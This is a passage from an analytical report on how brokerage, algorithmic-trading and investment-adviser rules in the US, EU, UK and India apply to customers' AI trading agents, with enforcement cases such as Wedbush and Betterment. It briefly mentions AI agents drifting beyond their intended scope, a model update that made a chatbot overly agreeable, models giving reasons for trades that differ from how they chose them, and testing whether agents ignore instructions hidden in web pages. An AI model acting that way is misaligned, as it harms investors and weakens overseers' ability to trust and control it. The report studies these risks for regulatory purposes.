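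Quimbee's *In the Matter of Wedbush Securities Inc*, a case summary for law students, describes a broker with little control over its customers' trading. Wedbush relied on customers to approve individual traders. It did not directly disable traders, and nothing prevented a disabled trader from getting a new ID. It once told a platform's provider to close a route for orders that can execute despite better prices elsewhere, but a customer reopened the route and used it. Wedbush had no controls against wash sales, in which a trader buys from itself to fake activity, or layering, in which a trader places orders to create a false impression of demand. Its president still certified that the firm complied with the rule, relying on an internal audit that did not mention market access controls.

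Wedbush settled with the SEC in November 2014. It admitted wrongdoing, which settling firms seldom do, paid a $2.44 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant. Two of its officials paid a combined total of a little over $85,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

Robinhood's agent accounts differ from this in an important way. Every order from an agent passes through Robinhood's own server, where the company can refuse it, and Robinhood knows which customer it came from. But Robinhood knows little about the agents its customers connect, just as Wedbush did not know the traders behind its customers. A customer can also disconnect a misbehaving agent and connect the same model again through another application, a bit like Wedbush's traders with their new IDs. Anonymity was only part of the trouble at Wedbush, though. The firm had also left its customers to police their traders,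 and the SEC would presumably take the same view of a broker that left customers to police their agents.

### Robinhood's approval bots

The second case is about a broker's own software. Before a customer can trade options, a broker must review the customer's experience, finances and goals, and a principal must approve the account. Robinhood gave most of this job to algorithms it called "option account approval bots", with only limited oversight by principals. FINRA found that the bots often approved customers based on inconsistent or illogical information. Robinhood approved thousands of customers who failed its own criteria or had red flags in their accounts.

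FINRA also found that from January 2018 to February 2021 Robinhood Financial failed to reasonably supervise the technology behind its core services. That period included the March 2020 outages, when customers could not trade. In June 2021, FINRA fined the company $57 million for these and other failures and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution. Robinhood settled without admitting or denying the findings.

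The bots only checked answers on a form and were not AI agents, but the same principle applies to AI. A firm that replaces a supervisor with software has to supervise the software. This will matter if brokers use AI to monitor customers' agents, which may be the only practical way to keep up with the volume of tool calls. FINRA's chapter on generative AI suggests that a firm relying on such tools for supervision consider the model's "integrity, reliability and accuracy" in its procedures.

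The case also shows a problem with letting agents trade options, as Robinhood now does. The approval process assesses the customer's knowledge of options. When an agent chooses the contracts, that knowledge helps only if the customer reviews the trades, and a customer who has turned off trade approvals may never do so. A broker could follow the options rules fully, with a person carefully reading every application, and still learn nothing about the agent that will trade.

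### When nobody has recommended anything

These checks don't cover whether a trade is a good idea. Regulation Best Interest does, but only when a broker makes a recommendation. The broker then has to disclose the important facts, deal with its conflicts of interest and keep written policies for complying with the rule. It must also understand the investment, have reason to believe that it suits this customer, and not recommend a series of trades that is excessive when taken together.

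Agent accounts most obviously lack the last of these. Suppose an agent with $2,000 buys and sells 25 shares of XYZ forty times a day. If the gap between the buying and selling price is two cents, each round trip costs 50 cents and a day's trading costs $20. Even if the price of XYZ never changes, most of the account is gone within five months. Every order is small, affordable and correctly priced, so the Market Access Rule doesn't block any of them. A broker that had recommended those trades would be in serious trouble, since this is more or less what the McMahons accused their broker of doing. When the customer's own agent makes the trades, Robinhood has no duty under Regulation Best Interest to mention the problem, and Robinhood earns a share of the spread on trades that go to market makers.

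The regulation also covers recommendations about what type of account to open. Telling a particular customer that an agent account would suit their portfolio might well count as a recommendation by Robinhood, but an advertisement telling everyone that they are missing out probably would not.

The regulation may even discourage brokers from monitoring accounts. When the SEC adopted it in 2019, it said that brokers have no general duty to monitor. But if a broker agrees to monitor an account, its silence can amount to a recommendation to hold what is there, and the broker is responsible for that recommendation. This gives brokers a reason to state in their terms that they do not monitor accounts, as Robinhood's agent terms do. Robinhood may have included that line for other reasons, since companies have many reasons to disclaim responsibility for someone else's chatbot. Still, a broker that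 offered to monitor its customers' agents would take on more legal risk than one that made no such offer.

Even when a broker makes no recommendation, FINRA's Rule 2090 requires it to know the essential facts about every customer and about the authority of each person who acts for the customer. If a customer's brother places the trades, the broker has to find out what he is authorized to do. An AI agent is not a person, so the rule as written doesn't require the broker to find out what the agent is authorized to do. FINRA could extend the rule to agents with a short amendment. Of the changes regulators might make, this one looks like the least trouble for brokers, who already ask customers to link each agent to an account.

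### What FINRA has told brokers about AI agents

FINRA's 2026 annual oversight report, released on December 9, 2025, has a separate chapter on generative AI (FINRA, 2025). According to *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a client note from the law firm Debevoise, this edition was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents. FINRA warned that agents may exceed their authority or leave no clear trail, that general-purpose agents may lack the specialist knowledge needed for financial work, and that badly designed goals may lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors or markets. It suggested that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used and when, and deciding where a person should review the results.

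In a January 2026 post, Ruppert listed the kinds of agent that brokers were beginning to explore. One was the "trade execution agent", which analyzes the market, generates a strategy and carries out trades with varying degrees of human oversight. He described it neutrally and noted that the post created no new requirements.

FINRA's advice was more cautious in the 2027 edition of its oversight report, published on December 7. A quarter of its member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). FINRA warned that agents can drift beyond their intended scope and compound errors that began as hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. It suggested practices such as giving agents narrow access to systems, logging their actions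 in detail, making clear who has the authority to shut them down, and keeping them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether.

These suggestions are for agents that firms use in their own business, whereas Robinhood's agent accounts are meant to let an agent into a trading system. A broker could follow the suggestions, even bar its own AI from placing any trades, and still accept trades from its customers' AI.

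There is a reasonable case for treating a brokerage's own agent differently from an outside agent that a customer connects. The brokerage's agent might be able to reach every customer's account, though those customers never agreed to let it trade. An outside agent reaches one account, whose owner chose to connect it and decided how much money to give it. This is a good reason to worry more about the brokerage's agent when the concern is customers losing money without their consent. It is a weaker reason when the concern is the agents' effect on the market, because a brokerage can test its own agent, read its logs and control which model it runs on, but can do little of that with an outside agent.

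The distinction doesn't hold for the agent inside Robinhood's app, because a company that offers its own agent seems to be using generative AI in the course of its business. On that reading, FINRA's suggestion is not to offer the product, or at least not in its present form. Robinhood can reply that the customer sets the agent up and tells it what to do, and that a suggested practice is not a rule. FINRA's examiners will have to decide whether the agent is Robinhood's or the customer's.

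FINRA also reports a notable increase in account takeovers, in which criminals use stolen logins to trade in other people's accounts, sometimes to push up the price of a small company's stock. Criminals may also be able to get into accounts through agent connections. Their orders might be hard to tell from an agent's, since some customers ask their agents to buy obscure stocks at three in the morning. Detailed logs and a clear power to shut an agent down would help, and neither requires the broker to see inside the model. Robinhood already has the data and control it needs for both, so it could adopt them for outside agents without building much. FINRA has so far suggested these measures only for agents that brokers run themselves.

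## What the law asks of those who trade by algorithm

The Market Access Rule requires the same checks on an order whether a person or a program chose it. Rules on algorithmic trading also cover the program itself, including how its owner tests it, who may change it and who watches it run. Regulators wrote most of these rules for professional firms, though India has written some for ordinary customers. The European Union has the most detailed rules, while the United States relies mostly on guidance. All of these rules predate Robinhood's agent accounts, and most seem to be written for programs that do the same thing each time they get the same information.

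### The European Union's rulebook

EU law treats trading as algorithmic if a computer determines any part of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. Most of the duties of firms that trade this way come from *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, known as RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018.

Before using a new algorithm, a firm must test it, and a person chosen by senior management must authorize it. The tests must show that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", does not contribute to disorderly trading and still works when markets are under stress. The firm must run them in an environment separate from live trading. It may use a test environment provided by an exchange or a software vendor, but it remains responsible for the testing.

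The firm must then introduce the algorithm gradually, setting limits in advance on how many securities it may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build and the number of trading venues it may use. The European Commission wanted these limits to be cautious, with closer monitoring at the start, even for an algorithm that had already worked well on another venue. A designated person must review every material change, and the firm must record what changed and when, who made the change and who approved it.

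While the algorithm is trading, the trader in charge of it and risk staff who do not report to that trader must monitor it in real time. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. The firm must be able to cancel all its open orders at once. It must also set a limit on repeated executions, after which the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. This limit would help if an AI agent got stuck in a loop.

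Once a year the firm must assess its algorithms, controls and compliance with the law, and write up the results. Risk staff draft the report, internal auditors check it, senior managers approve it, and the firm must fix any problems it finds. The assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

Some firms let clients send orders to an exchange under the firm's own trading code, an arrangement called direct electronic access. RTS 6, like the US rule, requires the firm's controls to be separate from the client's and lets only the firm change them. It goes further than the US rule in requiring the firm to examine the client's strategies, systems, past trading and finances before granting access, and to reassess the client's controls every year. If the client uses another company's trading software, the firm must make sure the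 software has pre-trade controls equivalent to those in RTS 6. Wedbush, which barely knew who was trading through it, would have failed the requirement to examine clients before granting access.

### What European regulators have said about AI

RTS 6 does not mention AI. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) gives national regulators a common reading of the rules, including for AI. The briefing is not binding, but the law firm CMS's client note *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

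ESMA interprets algorithmic trading broadly. If a program chooses the stock and the quantity, the trading is algorithmic even if a person then approves the order. It is not algorithmic if the program only points out an opportunity and a person places the order by hand. So a trader who reads ChatGPT's suggestion and types in an order for 25 shares of XYZ falls outside the rules, while one who taps "approve" on the same order, prepared by an agent, falls inside them. It makes sense to treat these identical trades differently because people can easily tap a button without reading the order, and traders could easily avoid the rules if one tap were enough to exempt them.

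ESMA applies existing duties to firms that use AI. Their yearly assessment should cover AI. Compliance staff must already have a general understanding of the firm's algorithms, so ESMA concludes that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. CMS points out that many AI tools may not be explainable. That is probably true of large language models, which can give a reason for a trade that doesn't match how they arrived at it.

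ESMA also tells firms to consider, when setting order limits, whether their trading signals come from "non-deterministic" technology, such as generative AI, which can produce different outputs from the same input. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, another law firm's note, highlights a related warning that a firm may make a series of small adjustments, none of which seems to need a new test, and end up with an algorithm that behaves quite differently from the one it tested.

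The EU's AI Act adds little to the law on algorithmic trading. Its heaviest duties apply to uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, and algorithmic trading is not among them, although the list is reviewed every year.

Britain kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how well a sample of principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, follow it. According to Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, the weaknesses included incomplete documents, inconsistent testing records, unclear ownership of controls and uneven technical knowledge among compliance staff. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* adds that the FCA told firms to update their testing as technology changes. The FCA later disclosed, in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), that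 it had required two firms to give attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm will fix a problem.

These specialist firms had been subject to the rules for more than seven years, and some still couldn't produce consistent records of their tests. A retail broker asked to test its customers' agents would be much less prepared. The FCA addressed those agents in a separate statement in November 2026.

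### Guidance and registration in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of RTS 6 for shares. FINRA applies its general supervision rule to brokers' algorithms. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09*, from March 2015, states that firms must have procedures for reviewing and testing the algorithms they use, and suggests practices. FINRA drew most of these practices from its own investigations, some of which found firms without proper controls against wash sales and excessive message traffic.

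Many of FINRA's suggestions resemble the European requirements. It suggests that firms consider testing new code away from live trading, starting with a small pilot, tracking changes and being able to switch an algorithm off quickly. It also suggests that firms keep old versions of their code and have each algorithm tested by people who did not write it. Firms should have a short description of each strategy, so that a supervisor can understand the algorithm's purpose without reading the code, and should watch for problems caused by several algorithms interacting. FINRA warned that following these suggestions would not necessarily satisfy a firm's legal duties.

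A year later, in April 2016, the SEC approved a FINRA rule requiring a broker's employees to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm, or if they supervise or direct that work day to day. FINRA explained the rule in its Regulatory Notice 16-21, and it took effect in January 2017. To register, employees must pass an exam on trading and its rules. The requirement applies to the lead developer, not to every programmer on the team. If a broker buys a ready-made algorithm, the employee who monitors its performance must register.

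The reasoning is that a developer who knows the law against wash sales is less likely to write a program that makes them. That works when the developer decides what the program does, but a language model's behavior comes mostly from its training, and the people who trained it usually work for a company that FINRA does not regulate.

### The futures rule that never took effect

In December 2015 the CFTC, the US futures regulator, proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, which was closer to the European rulebook. According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the proposal would have required pre-trade controls from the automated trader, its broker and the exchange. Certain trading firms would have had to register with the CFTC even though they held no customers' money, and to hand over their source code without a subpoena.

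Exchanges, trade associations and others sent 54 comment letters that together objected to all of these features. In November 2016 the CFTC issued a revised version with controls at two levels instead of three and new options for firms that used another company's trading system. It also limited registration to large traders, with a threshold of 20,000 contracts a day. The objections continued, and in June 2020 the commission voted three to two to withdraw the project.

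Heath Tarbert, then the chairman, argued that Regulation AT rested on an assumption that automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading. He also thought the regulation would have fixed in place a list of controls drawn up in 2015 while markets and computers kept changing. The second argument has held up fairly well, since nobody in 2015 would have listed a control for a language model that misreads a request. But Europe adopted a detailed list at about the same time, and regulators there have extended it to AI through guidance.

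The CFTC proposed three principles to replace Regulation AT (FIA, *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal*, 2020). Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, put every electronic order through pre-trade controls, and tell the CFTC promptly about serious disruptions. The principles do not prescribe particular controls, and an exchange is not automatically liable when a disruption happens anyway, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT*. The commission adopted the principles on December 8, 2020 (Rosen, *CFTC approves electronic trading and bankruptcy rulemakings in year's final open meeting*, 2020).

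The principles place duties on exchanges but not on traders. An older CFTC rule requires the firms that clear futures trades to screen customers' orders against risk limits, but no CFTC rule requires anyone to test the programs that send those orders.

### India's rules for ordinary customers

More and more ordinary investors in India wanted to trade by algorithm, and many were buying strategies from software companies that the country's securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), did not regulate. SEBI responded with a circular, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025).

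The circular makes the broker the principal and the software company its legal agent. The broker is therefore responsible for what the software company does through the broker's connection, and must handle customers' complaints about it. Robinhood's terms do nearly the opposite. Exchanges approve the software companies, and brokers may deal only with those on the approved list. SEBI does not regulate the software companies directly.

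Every order from an algorithm must carry a unique identifier issued by the exchange, which lets the exchange trace a run of strange orders to one algorithm and shut off that algorithm alone. A broker must get the exchange's permission before offering an algorithm, and again if anyone modifies it. Exchanges are responsible for testing algorithms in simulation and monitoring their behavior.

The rules are lighter for customers who write their own programs. They have to register an algorithm only if it exceeds ten orders per second. Below that rate, their orders carry a generic tag and the individual strategy needs no approval, according to *SEBI Algo Trading Rules and Regulations in India*, a guide from the Indian broker FYERS. A customer may share a registered algorithm only with a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents.

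SEBI is strictest about algorithms whose logic the user cannot see. It calls an algorithm "white box" if its rules are open and anyone could replicate its decisions, and "black box" otherwise. The provider of a black-box algorithm must register as a research analyst, a regulated profession in India, and keep a detailed research report on each one. If the logic changes, the provider must register it as a new algorithm and write a new report.

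### How India's rules have worked so far

SEBI planned to start its algorithmic trading rules on August 1, 2025, but the exchanges issued the operating details only on July 22, and a week later SEBI postponed the start to October. Most brokers still needed more time by then, so SEBI (2025) let those that were ready begin on October 1 and gave the others a series of deadlines. Brokers that missed the deadlines could not sign up new customers for algorithmic trading from January 5, 2026. The rules have applied to every broker since April 1, 2026.

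Most customers have noticed the security requirements more than anything else. Brokers may accept an algorithm's orders only from a static IP address, a fixed internet address that the customer has registered. Angel One, another Indian broker, told customers that this rule covers programs they write themselves. Customers must also log in with two-factor authentication every trading day, according to FYERS's *What are the new SEBI rules for retail algo trading*. For people trading below ten orders per second, Tradejini's *What SEBI's New Algo Trading Rules Mean For You* describes the effect as mostly operational, with little change to the trading itself.

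The system was still changing in November 2026, when the National Stock Exchange tightened the rules on static addresses for retail algorithm traders, according to Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026). The evidence so far is about compliance, not about whether customers lose less money or exchanges catch faulty algorithms sooner. Eight months is also a short time to judge rules meant partly for rare accidents.

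SEBI is now preparing separate guidelines on AI. In October its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, described a tiered framework with accountability standards and human oversight, along with a possible "sandbox" for testing new tools under supervision (IANS, *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms*, 2026). The following month he promised a "human-in-the-loop" approach to critical decisions (IANS, *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets*, 2026). His remarks concerned companies that SEBI regulates, so it is unclear how far the guidelines will apply to an agent that a customer connects.

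### One agent under each set of rules

For example, a customer could have an agent that builds a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. The agent could run on an outside company's language model and buy 25 shares of XYZ as one of its trades.

In the EU, RTS 6 applies to investment firms, so the customer has no duties under it. The rules would require the broker to vet and monitor the customer if the service counted as direct electronic access, but the service probably doesn't. A companion regulation, 2017/565, excludes ordinary online brokerage as long as clients can't control the fraction of a second in which an order enters the market, and an agent that takes several seconds to choose a stock has no such control.

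ESMA's briefing gives another basis for holding the broker responsible. If one market participant's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA considers the executing firm to be engaged in algorithmic trading, and if only one of the two is an investment firm, that firm is responsible. Read literally, this would make the broker answerable under RTS 6 for every agent its customers connect. CMS doubts that ESMA meant anything so broad. It says how this would work is unclear and suggests that the idea may apply only to outsourced trading. The doubt seems justified, because in ESMA's own example one firm generates the order and another executes it, and because a literal reading would also require brokers to test every amateur's trading script.

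The in-app agent is a simpler case. If an EU broker offers an agent built on an American model, the broker is using a third party's algorithm, and ESMA holds that the investment firm is then "fully and solely responsible". The broker would need a contract with the AI company that gave it access to test records and let it suspend the agent without asking permission. It could get such a contract for the two or three models in its app, but not for every model that customers might connect from outside, because it has no dealings with the companies that make them.

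In the US, FINRA's notice is about algorithms that brokers use, so it doesn't cover an agent that a customer brings. Nobody has to register as that agent's designer either, because neither the customer nor the engineers who trained the model work for a broker. For an agent built into a broker's app, there is a good case that the employee in charge of its instructions and tools has designed a program that generates orders and should therefore register. FINRA requires registration even for the person who monitors an algorithm bought off the shelf, so it would be odd if nobody had to register for this agent, even if the broker objects that the customer chooses the strategy. If the customer's own agent trades futures, the exchange's controls apply to the orders, and no one has to examine the agent.

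In India, a language model closely fits the definition of a black box, because the customer can't see how it works and the same instruction may produce a different portfolio a second time. A software company that sold such an agent to the public would have to register as a research analyst and get onto an exchange's list. But a customer who sets up the agent alone could argue that it is their own program. SEBI's exemption is for investors who develop algorithms "using programming knowledge", and it is unclear whether writing instructions in English counts.

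If the exemption applies, the order-rate threshold makes it very generous. India's main stock exchange trades shares for six and a quarter hours a day, so a program that stays at ten orders a second could send 225,000 orders a day, while our agent might send thirty. A limit on speed made sense when the main worry was software that floods an exchange with orders, but it does not catch an agent that slowly buys the wrong thing.

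The generic tag has a similar weakness. In the XYZ sell-off, an exchange could see that programs placed the orders, but not that the same language model was behind them. The static address is more of an obstacle to AI agents. An agent running on the customer's own computer can use a registered address, but one running on an AI company's servers would send orders from addresses the customer doesn't control, and an Indian broker would have to reject them. The daily login prevents an agent from trading for weeks while its owner forgets about it, although the owner can log in without checking what it bought.

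### Testing a program that gives different answers

A conventional algorithm gives the same result each time it is tested, if nothing changes. A language model writes its answer one word at a time, usually choosing among likely words with some randomness. If the customer's agent reads "buy 25 shares of XYZ" correctly once, it may still misread it the next time. The tester has to run the same instruction many times and estimate how often the agent gets it wrong.

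Testers need many runs to catch rare errors. An agent that misreads an order's size once in every thousand instructions has about a 74% chance of getting through 300 test runs without a mistake. After 300 clean runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs. If 200,000 customers each gave their agent one instruction a day, that rate would still mean 200 wrong orders daily.

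Companies can reduce the randomness in a model's output, which is sensible for trading. The benefit is limited because an agent that reads live prices and news almost never gets the same input twice, and rewording a request can change what the model does. Test results therefore hold only for instructions and market conditions similar to those in the test.

Open-ended instructions are harder to test. When the instruction is to buy $100 of a stock after each 2% drop, every run is either right or wrong, but no one can specify the correct portfolio of little-known AI suppliers to test against. RTS 6 requires that an algorithm not behave in an unintended manner, but the customer never had an intention about XYZ in particular. A tester can still check whether the agent stayed within its budget, bought only shares of companies that fit the description and refused to follow instructions hidden in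 a web page. These tests are useful, but an agent could pass all of them and still choose badly.

It also matters who runs the trials. The AI company can run thousands but doesn't know the customer's instruction, and the customer, who does, is unlikely to try it 3,000 times. A broker could offer a practice account with live prices and pretend money, much as RTS 6 lets firms use a test environment supplied by someone else. A practice account wouldn't catch rare errors, but it would show a beginner within a week whether the agent trades far more than expected.

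Since no test will catch everything, the duties that apply once an algorithm is live probably apply to AI agents better than the testing duties do. Cautious starting limits and real-time monitoring do not depend on predicting what the agent will do. Opening an agent account with $200 resembles controlled deployment, except that a trading firm has to set its limits before it begins, while a customer can add $20,000 the next morning after one good day.

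### Who reports a new model

AI companies update their models often, sometimes under the same name. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT within days because it had made the chatbot too agreeable. A trading agent with that fault might praise whatever the customer already wanted to buy. The agent would behave differently without any change to the customer's instructions or the broker's software.

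Under ESMA's briefing, a firm should consider a new test when someone retrains a machine-learning component, replaces an outside provider, or changes the logic that determines an order's price, timing or size. For an in-app agent, the broker can do this if the AI company has promised to give notice of updates. Otherwise the broker has to record changes it doesn't know about, along with the name of the person who made them. For an outside agent, the same list would also require a new test every time the customer edited the instructions or switched from ChatGPT to Claude.

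US rules don't require anyone to report a change to an AI model that trading agents use. FINRA only suggests that brokers keep track of changes to their own trading code and of the model versions they use. An AI company can change a model used by 100,000 customers' agents without notifying FINRA, the SEC or the brokers.

India's circular comes closest to addressing changes made after approval. Brokers must seek the exchange's approval to modify an algorithm, and providers of black-box algorithms must register them again when the logic changes. But a small software company that builds its agent on someone else's model may not learn of an update until its customers complain. If exchanges treated every model update as new logic, they would have to reapprove the same agents every few weeks, but otherwise their approvals would soon refer to models no longer in use. Either way, agents that customers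 build for themselves would escape these requirements as long as they placed fewer than ten orders a second.

India's exchange tags would be more useful if they also included the name and version of the model that chose each order. A regulator could then see whether a model's orders changed after an update, even if nobody had reported the update. Brokers mostly can't add this information today, because an application connecting through MCP normally gives its own name and version rather than the model's. A broker may therefore learn that an order came from ChatGPT without learning which model ChatGPT was running.

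## What automated investment advisers owe their clients

Automated advisers, or "robo-advisers", are registered investment advisers that choose and manage portfolios by algorithm, often with little human contact. In 2023 the SEC penalized one of them, Betterment, partly for changing its code without telling clients. Nobody in the United States has to report a change to the AI model behind a customer's trading agent. A customer who wants software to build a portfolio can use Betterment or connect an AI agent to a Robinhood account, but only Betterment owes that customer a fiduciary duty.

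### The duty, with or without software

The Supreme Court found a fiduciary duty in the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which does not define one, in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). It reasoned that Congress had meant to eliminate, or at least expose, conflicts of interest that could bias an adviser. The SEC enforces the duty through the Act's ban on defrauding clients, and under one part of that ban it only has to show that the adviser was negligent.

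The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides an adviser's fiduciary duty into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Under the duty of care, an adviser must give advice in the client's best interest, seek best execution of trades if it chooses the broker, and monitor the client's situation for as long as the relationship calls for it. Under the duty of loyalty, it must eliminate its conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

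An adviser has to know a client to judge what is in that client's best interest. For an ordinary investor, the SEC expects the adviser to ask about finances, experience, financial sophistication and goals, and generally to update the answers when the client's circumstances change, such as at retirement. The adviser must then reasonably believe that its advice suits the client. Options that offset a risk already in the portfolio might suit a cautious client, but the same options might not if bought as a bet.

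An adviser's duties also depend on the service it provides. A firm that a client pays once for a financial plan need not monitor the portfolio afterwards, but one that manages the portfolio for an ongoing fee must.

An adviser's fiduciary duty does not depend on how it arrives at its advice. When its staff issued guidance on robo-advisers, the SEC (2017) announced that these firms are subject to the fiduciary obligations of the Investment Advisers Act like any other registered adviser, and its 2019 interpretation repeats the point. The firm that agreed to look after the client's money owes the duty and cannot pass it to a program.

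In 2016 the Massachusetts Securities Division, which oversees smaller advisers in that state, said that fully automated advisers might be inherently unable to act as fiduciaries, partly because they collect so little information about each client. That was a fair worry, since most robo-advisers rely on an online questionnaire.

SEC staff guidance for automated advisers covers disclosure, suitability and compliance programs, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. On suitability, it suggests that firms consider whether their client questionnaires gather enough information to support the advice and whether they catch contradictory answers, which Robinhood's options approval bots often failed to do. On compliance, it suggests testing the code before and after it goes into use, checking that changes do not harm client accounts, and overseeing any outside company that writes or owns the code.

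These suggestions were manageable for the robo-advisers of 2017, most of which sorted clients into a modest number of index-fund portfolios. An adviser that let a language model choose individual stocks would have the same duty but find testing much harder, and it would also have to oversee the company that supplied the model.

### Clauses that excuse the adviser

Section 215(a) of the Advisers Act voids any contract term that binds a person to waive compliance with the Act, much as section 29(a) does for the Exchange Act. The SEC concludes that no client, however sophisticated, can waive the fiduciary duty. An adviser may not disclaim its role as a fiduciary or obtain a blanket waiver of its conflicts of interest.

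An adviser and its client can agree to narrow the adviser's job. The SEC had written in a draft that an adviser could not "disclose or negotiate away" its fiduciary duty, and the American Bar Association's hedge fund lawyers objected that this cast doubt on ordinary agreements about what the adviser would do. The SEC changed the wording in response. An adviser could therefore agree only to buy $100 of a stock after every 2% drop, and it would owe care and loyalty in doing that, but it could not agree to manage the whole portfolio and disclaim responsibility for managing it badly.

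Advisers have tried to limit their liability with contract terms called hedge clauses. The SEC sees few if any circumstances in which a contract with an ordinary investor may include a clause that appears to excuse conduct for which the client could still sue despite it. Clients may believe the clause and never complain.

FamilyWealth, a pair of affiliated advisers in Florida and Texas that together manage about $527 million, used clauses of this kind for years. The SEC's *In the Matter of FamilyWealth Advisers, LLC and FamilyWealth Asset Management, LLC* (2026) quotes terms that excused the firms from liability except for gross negligence or worse. Another term required clients to cover losses the firms incurred by violating securities law, including through "willful or intentional misconduct". One clause said that clients kept their rights under federal and state securities law, but the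 SEC still found the agreements misleading when read as a whole.

FamilyWealth's compliance manuals prohibited hedge clauses. After an SEC examination, the firm dropped the indemnity in 2024 but kept the other two clauses until December. The Florida firm settled in January 2026, agreeing to pay $85,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Alston & Bird's *SEC Enforcement Order Targets Investment Advisory Hedge Clauses* (2026) notes that the SEC did not have to show that any client had been misled. The SEC had earlier brought a similar case against ClearPath Capital Partners over agreements and fund documents that went mainly to ordinary investors, according to Carlton Fields' *Investment Adviser Hedge Clauses*.

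Because of these cases, it matters a great deal whether the company behind a trading agent is an adviser. The Exchange Act voids a term that waives a broker's duties, but there is usually no further consequence. Under the Advisers Act, merely presenting such a term to an ordinary client can be a violation. If Robinhood were the adviser behind its in-app agent, its customers' promise to "assume all risk" would be a liability for Robinhood. Limiting the clause to what the law permits probably wouldn't protect Robinhood, because similar wording didn't protect FamilyWealth.

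In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a client can sue under the Investment Advisers Act to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and recover the fees, but not to recover investment losses. A client who paid $100 in fees and lost $5,000 could recover at most $100 under the Act and would have to seek the rest through state law or arbitration. The SEC is mostly responsible for enforcing the federal duty.

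### Wealthfront and the monitoring it promised

The SEC's first cases against robo-advisers came in December 2018. One was against Wealthfront, which managed over $11 billion, and concerned its tax-loss harvesting service. The software sells an investment that has fallen in value, so that the client can set the loss against taxable gains, and buys a similar one to keep the portfolio much the same. US tax law generally defers the loss if the client buys the same investment within 30 days before or after the sale. Tax lawyers call this a wash sale, which is unrelated to the sham trades that Wedbush failed to stop.

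Wealthfront told clients that it would monitor all their accounts for trades that might trigger wash sales. According to the SEC (2018), it failed to do so for a period of more than three years, and wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled in the service. Wealthfront paid $250,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

The harm was small, by Wealthfront's figures. In a statement quoted in InvestmentNews' *SEC charges Wealthfront and second robo-adviser for false disclosures*, the company said wash sales made up about 2.3% of the losses it harvested from 2014 to 2016 and reduced the average client's harvested losses from 5.8% of the portfolio a year to 5.67%. On a $50,000 portfolio, that is $65 less in harvested losses a year, worth about $20 to someone who pays tax at 30%.

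Wealthfront's defense is reasonable given the numbers, but the SEC penalized the firm for promising to monitor every account and not doing so. The firm did not have to make that promise, but once it did, someone had to check that the monitoring existed. If Robinhood were an adviser and its support team could not check an outside agent's trades against the customer's instructions as promised, it would have a similar problem, even if few customers ever needed the help.

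### Betterment and the scans that did not run

Betterment sold a similar service and said it scanned for losses daily. In January 2016 it began scanning every other day because of what it called constraints on trading volume, and it did not return to daily scans until April 2019, according to Financial Planning. The SEC estimated that clients lost $1.9 million in tax benefits as a result.

Norris McLaughlin's *Better Meant Than Delivered* explains that coding errors also stopped Betterment's software from harvesting losses, one in some 150 accounts and another in about 600 joint trust accounts. These clients missed about $1.1 million in benefits. Betterment discovered the errors only after inquiries from outside the firm. It had also failed to tell some clients about a limitation in its program, which accounts for roughly another $1 million in missed benefits.

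The SEC (2023) counted more than 25,000 affected accounts and about $4 million in lost benefits, an average of at most about $160 per account. Betterment agreed to pay $9 million, to be distributed to the clients, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also objected to Betterment's contract, which had let the firm change even important terms without advance notice, so clients had to keep checking the website for changes.

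A customer's statement shows a bad trade but not a scan that never ran. To find the fault, Betterment would have had to compare the accounts enrolled in the service with the accounts the software had scanned. An AI agent can fail in the same way. If a customer tells it to sell XYZ when the price falls 10%, and it stops checking the price after an update, the customer may not find out until XYZ has fallen 40%. Notifications about completed trades would not alert the customer, because the agent made no trade.

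Betterment's case is also relevant to updates to AI models. An automated adviser that switched to a model it knew traded differently would probably have to tell its clients if the difference was important. It could hardly rely instead on a contract clause that let it change the service at any time.

### Schwab and the cash

Charles Schwab's robo-adviser held part of each client's portfolio in cash, and Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much. The robo-adviser had no known bug, but the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) describes internal analyses showing that, under most market conditions, the cash would make clients less money for the same amount of risk.

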